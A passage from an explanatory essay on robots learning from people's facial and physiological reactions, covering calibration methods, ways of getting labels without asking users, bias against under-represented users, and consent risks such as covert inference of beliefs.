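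The neckband system worked best within a person, but the test was easy. The researchers picked the 5 per cent of samples used for training at random. Each person contributed about 3,600 samples at 12 per second, or five minutes of video, so the training samples were on average only 1.7 seconds apart, and nearly every video would have supplied a few. Since all the samples from a video had the same label, the network could have done well by recognising how the person was sitting during each video. The test therefore does not show whether the network would recognise a person's reaction to a failure in a video it was not trained on. Testing that would require keeping whole videos out of the training data.

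The models in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* also did well within each individual but were not tested on anyone new, a similar limitation that is acknowledged in the paper.

### Three ways to calibrate

Baseline subtraction is the simplest method. The system records the person while nothing much is happening, calculates the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each measurement, and converts every later reading into

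$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one observer's lowered-brow reading rises from 0.2 at rest to 3.2 when she frowns, while another's rises from 1.0 to 1.6. A decoder that looks for readings above 2 would miss the second frown. Calibration can fix this by dividing each person's rise by the standard deviation of her resting readings. If those standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.2, both frowns become $z = 3$. But if the second observer's is 0.6, her frown is only $z = 1$ and is easy to mistake for noise even after rescaling.

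Several systems already subtract a baseline. Santaniello and colleagues used a 20-second rest before each task, and Xu and colleagues used the 200 milliseconds before each move. Cui and colleagues used a running average of the head readings, which adapts when an observer shifts in her chair. It also adapts to a lasting reaction, so if she hangs her head for long enough, the system will treat that as her normal posture.

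Fine-tuning takes a decoder trained on many people and continues training it on labelled recordings from one person. Engineers can adjust all the weights in small steps or retrain only the last layer, which lowers the risk of memorising a handful of examples. They should then test the decoder on a later stretch of recording. Fine-tuning can correct all three differences because the labels link the person's reactions to known rewards.

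A few labels may be enough to correct how the decoder interprets a single gesture. If 70 per cent of someone's smiles follow failures, there is a 92 per cent chance that most of a sample of 11 labelled smiles will too, though a reserved person may not smile 11 times in an hour. Learning how a whole face behaves takes many more labels.

Domain adaptation tries to do without labels by making the new person's recordings resemble the training data as a whole. A common version first calculates the average $\mu$ of each person's or group's measurements and the covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the measurements vary together. It then transforms each new reading:

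$$x' = C_{\text{old}}^{1/2}\,C_{\text{new}}^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_{\text{new}}) + \mu_{\text{old}}$$

The subtraction and $C_{\text{new}}^{-1/2}$ remove the new person's average and pattern of variation, and the other terms replace them with those of the training group. The decoder stays the same. Santaniello and colleagues suggest domain adaptation to improve their poor results on new people but did not test it.

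This method can go wrong if the new person has watched mostly failures. Her average expression is then displeased, and the transformation will move it to the training group's average, so the decoder will classify her displeasure as neutral. The method also cannot detect when a person's expressions mean the opposite of what they meant in the training group. If half of all events are good, a person who smiles at every failure smiles as often as one who smiles at every success. Their unlabelled recordings can look identical, so no method that uses only those recordings can tell them apart.

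### Labels without asking

Fine-tuning therefore needs labels, but asking a new owner to rate the robot would bring back the explicit feedback that reaction decoders were meant to replace.

One solution is to repeat the first stage of EMPATHIC for each owner. When an owner unpacks the robot, she could watch a few minutes of a game like Robotaxi, and her reactions could be labeled from the game's log. She would have to care about the outcome, which is harder to arrange without a stake like EMPATHIC's $12 in poker chips. Her reactions to the game would also have to mean the same as her reactions to the robot, so for her, premise 7 would depend on premise 6.

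The robot could also learn a user's reactions from events that it can judge for itself. If its gripper senses that it has dropped a cup, which few people want, the user's face in the next few seconds gives the decoder a labelled example of displeasure. These examples would cover accidents better than matters of taste, such as where the user likes her cups. People may also look startled by a crash but not by a cup on the wrong shelf.

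What people do next can also supply labels. If someone moves the cup to another shelf, the robot can label their expression from just before as disapproval. In the hallway, people volunteered information about 58 per cent of the coffee robot's errors. But people who neither speak up nor correct the robot would supply no labels, and their faces are probably the hardest to read.

Xie and colleagues' approach needs no labels for individual events, only the knowledge that random actions mostly fail. A robot could act randomly for a while and assume that the most common reaction means displeasure. This could reveal that a particular owner smiles at failures, but she would have to put up with a deliberately incompetent robot, and the robot could mistake boredom for disapproval.

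### People missing from the training data

Cui and colleagues warn that a robot may learn unexpected behaviour from people who are poorly represented in its training data. Their 17 observers were between 18 and 28. Thirteen had taken classes or otherwise studied AI without working in it, and only one was unfamiliar with AI and robotics. People who know how robots fail may react differently from an 80-year-old who has never encountered one. They add that a decoder interprets feedback in a particular context, so nobody should treat its output as a description of someone's character.

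Sensors can introduce bias before a decoder begins to learn. Huang and colleagues note that skin colour and dark hair may affect the light that fNIRS uses. In a preliminary check, models trained only on white participants were somewhat more accurate for white participants than for others. Only two of their 68 participants were Black, too few to measure how well the system works for Black users. A good average could hide low accuracy for a minority of users. If a decoder is 75 per cent accurate for nine tenths of its users and 55 per cent for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 73 per cent.

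Less expressive people can also lose influence over a robot that they share with more expressive people. Suppose two housemates prefer different ways of loading the dishwasher, and their preferences are equally strong. The decoder's output is 0.30 higher for the expressive housemate when the robot uses her method instead of the other, and 0.10 higher for the reserved housemate when it uses hers. A robot that adds up the decoded rewards will use the expressive housemate's method every time. Dividing each person's output by her own gap, $p_1 - p_0$, would give them equal weight, but it would also magnify the decoder's errors on the reserved housemate's reactions.

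### Reading people without consent

A reaction decoder requires no deliberate action from the person it observes, so someone could use it without that person's consent. Cui and colleagues give the example of recording people's reactions to advertisements, political messages or online content to infer their beliefs about sensitive topics or make the messages more persuasive. Cameras make this easier than EEG or fNIRS, which require the person to wear a device. Personal calibration adds to the risk because it makes the decoder more accurate for one person and usually requires storing recordings of them.

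Asking for consent can also change people's reactions. Unlike Robotaxi's observers, a robot's owner ought to know from the start that the robot may learn from her reactions. She may then begin to use her facial expressions to teach it, as some of the museum visitors did. A decoder trained on spontaneous expressions would have to interpret posed ones, and her calibration data might no longer match her behaviour. Cui and colleagues add that people who know the robot adapts to them could manipulate it. They give the example of a hospital robot moving through busy corridors, where one person's false reactions could disrupt everyone else.
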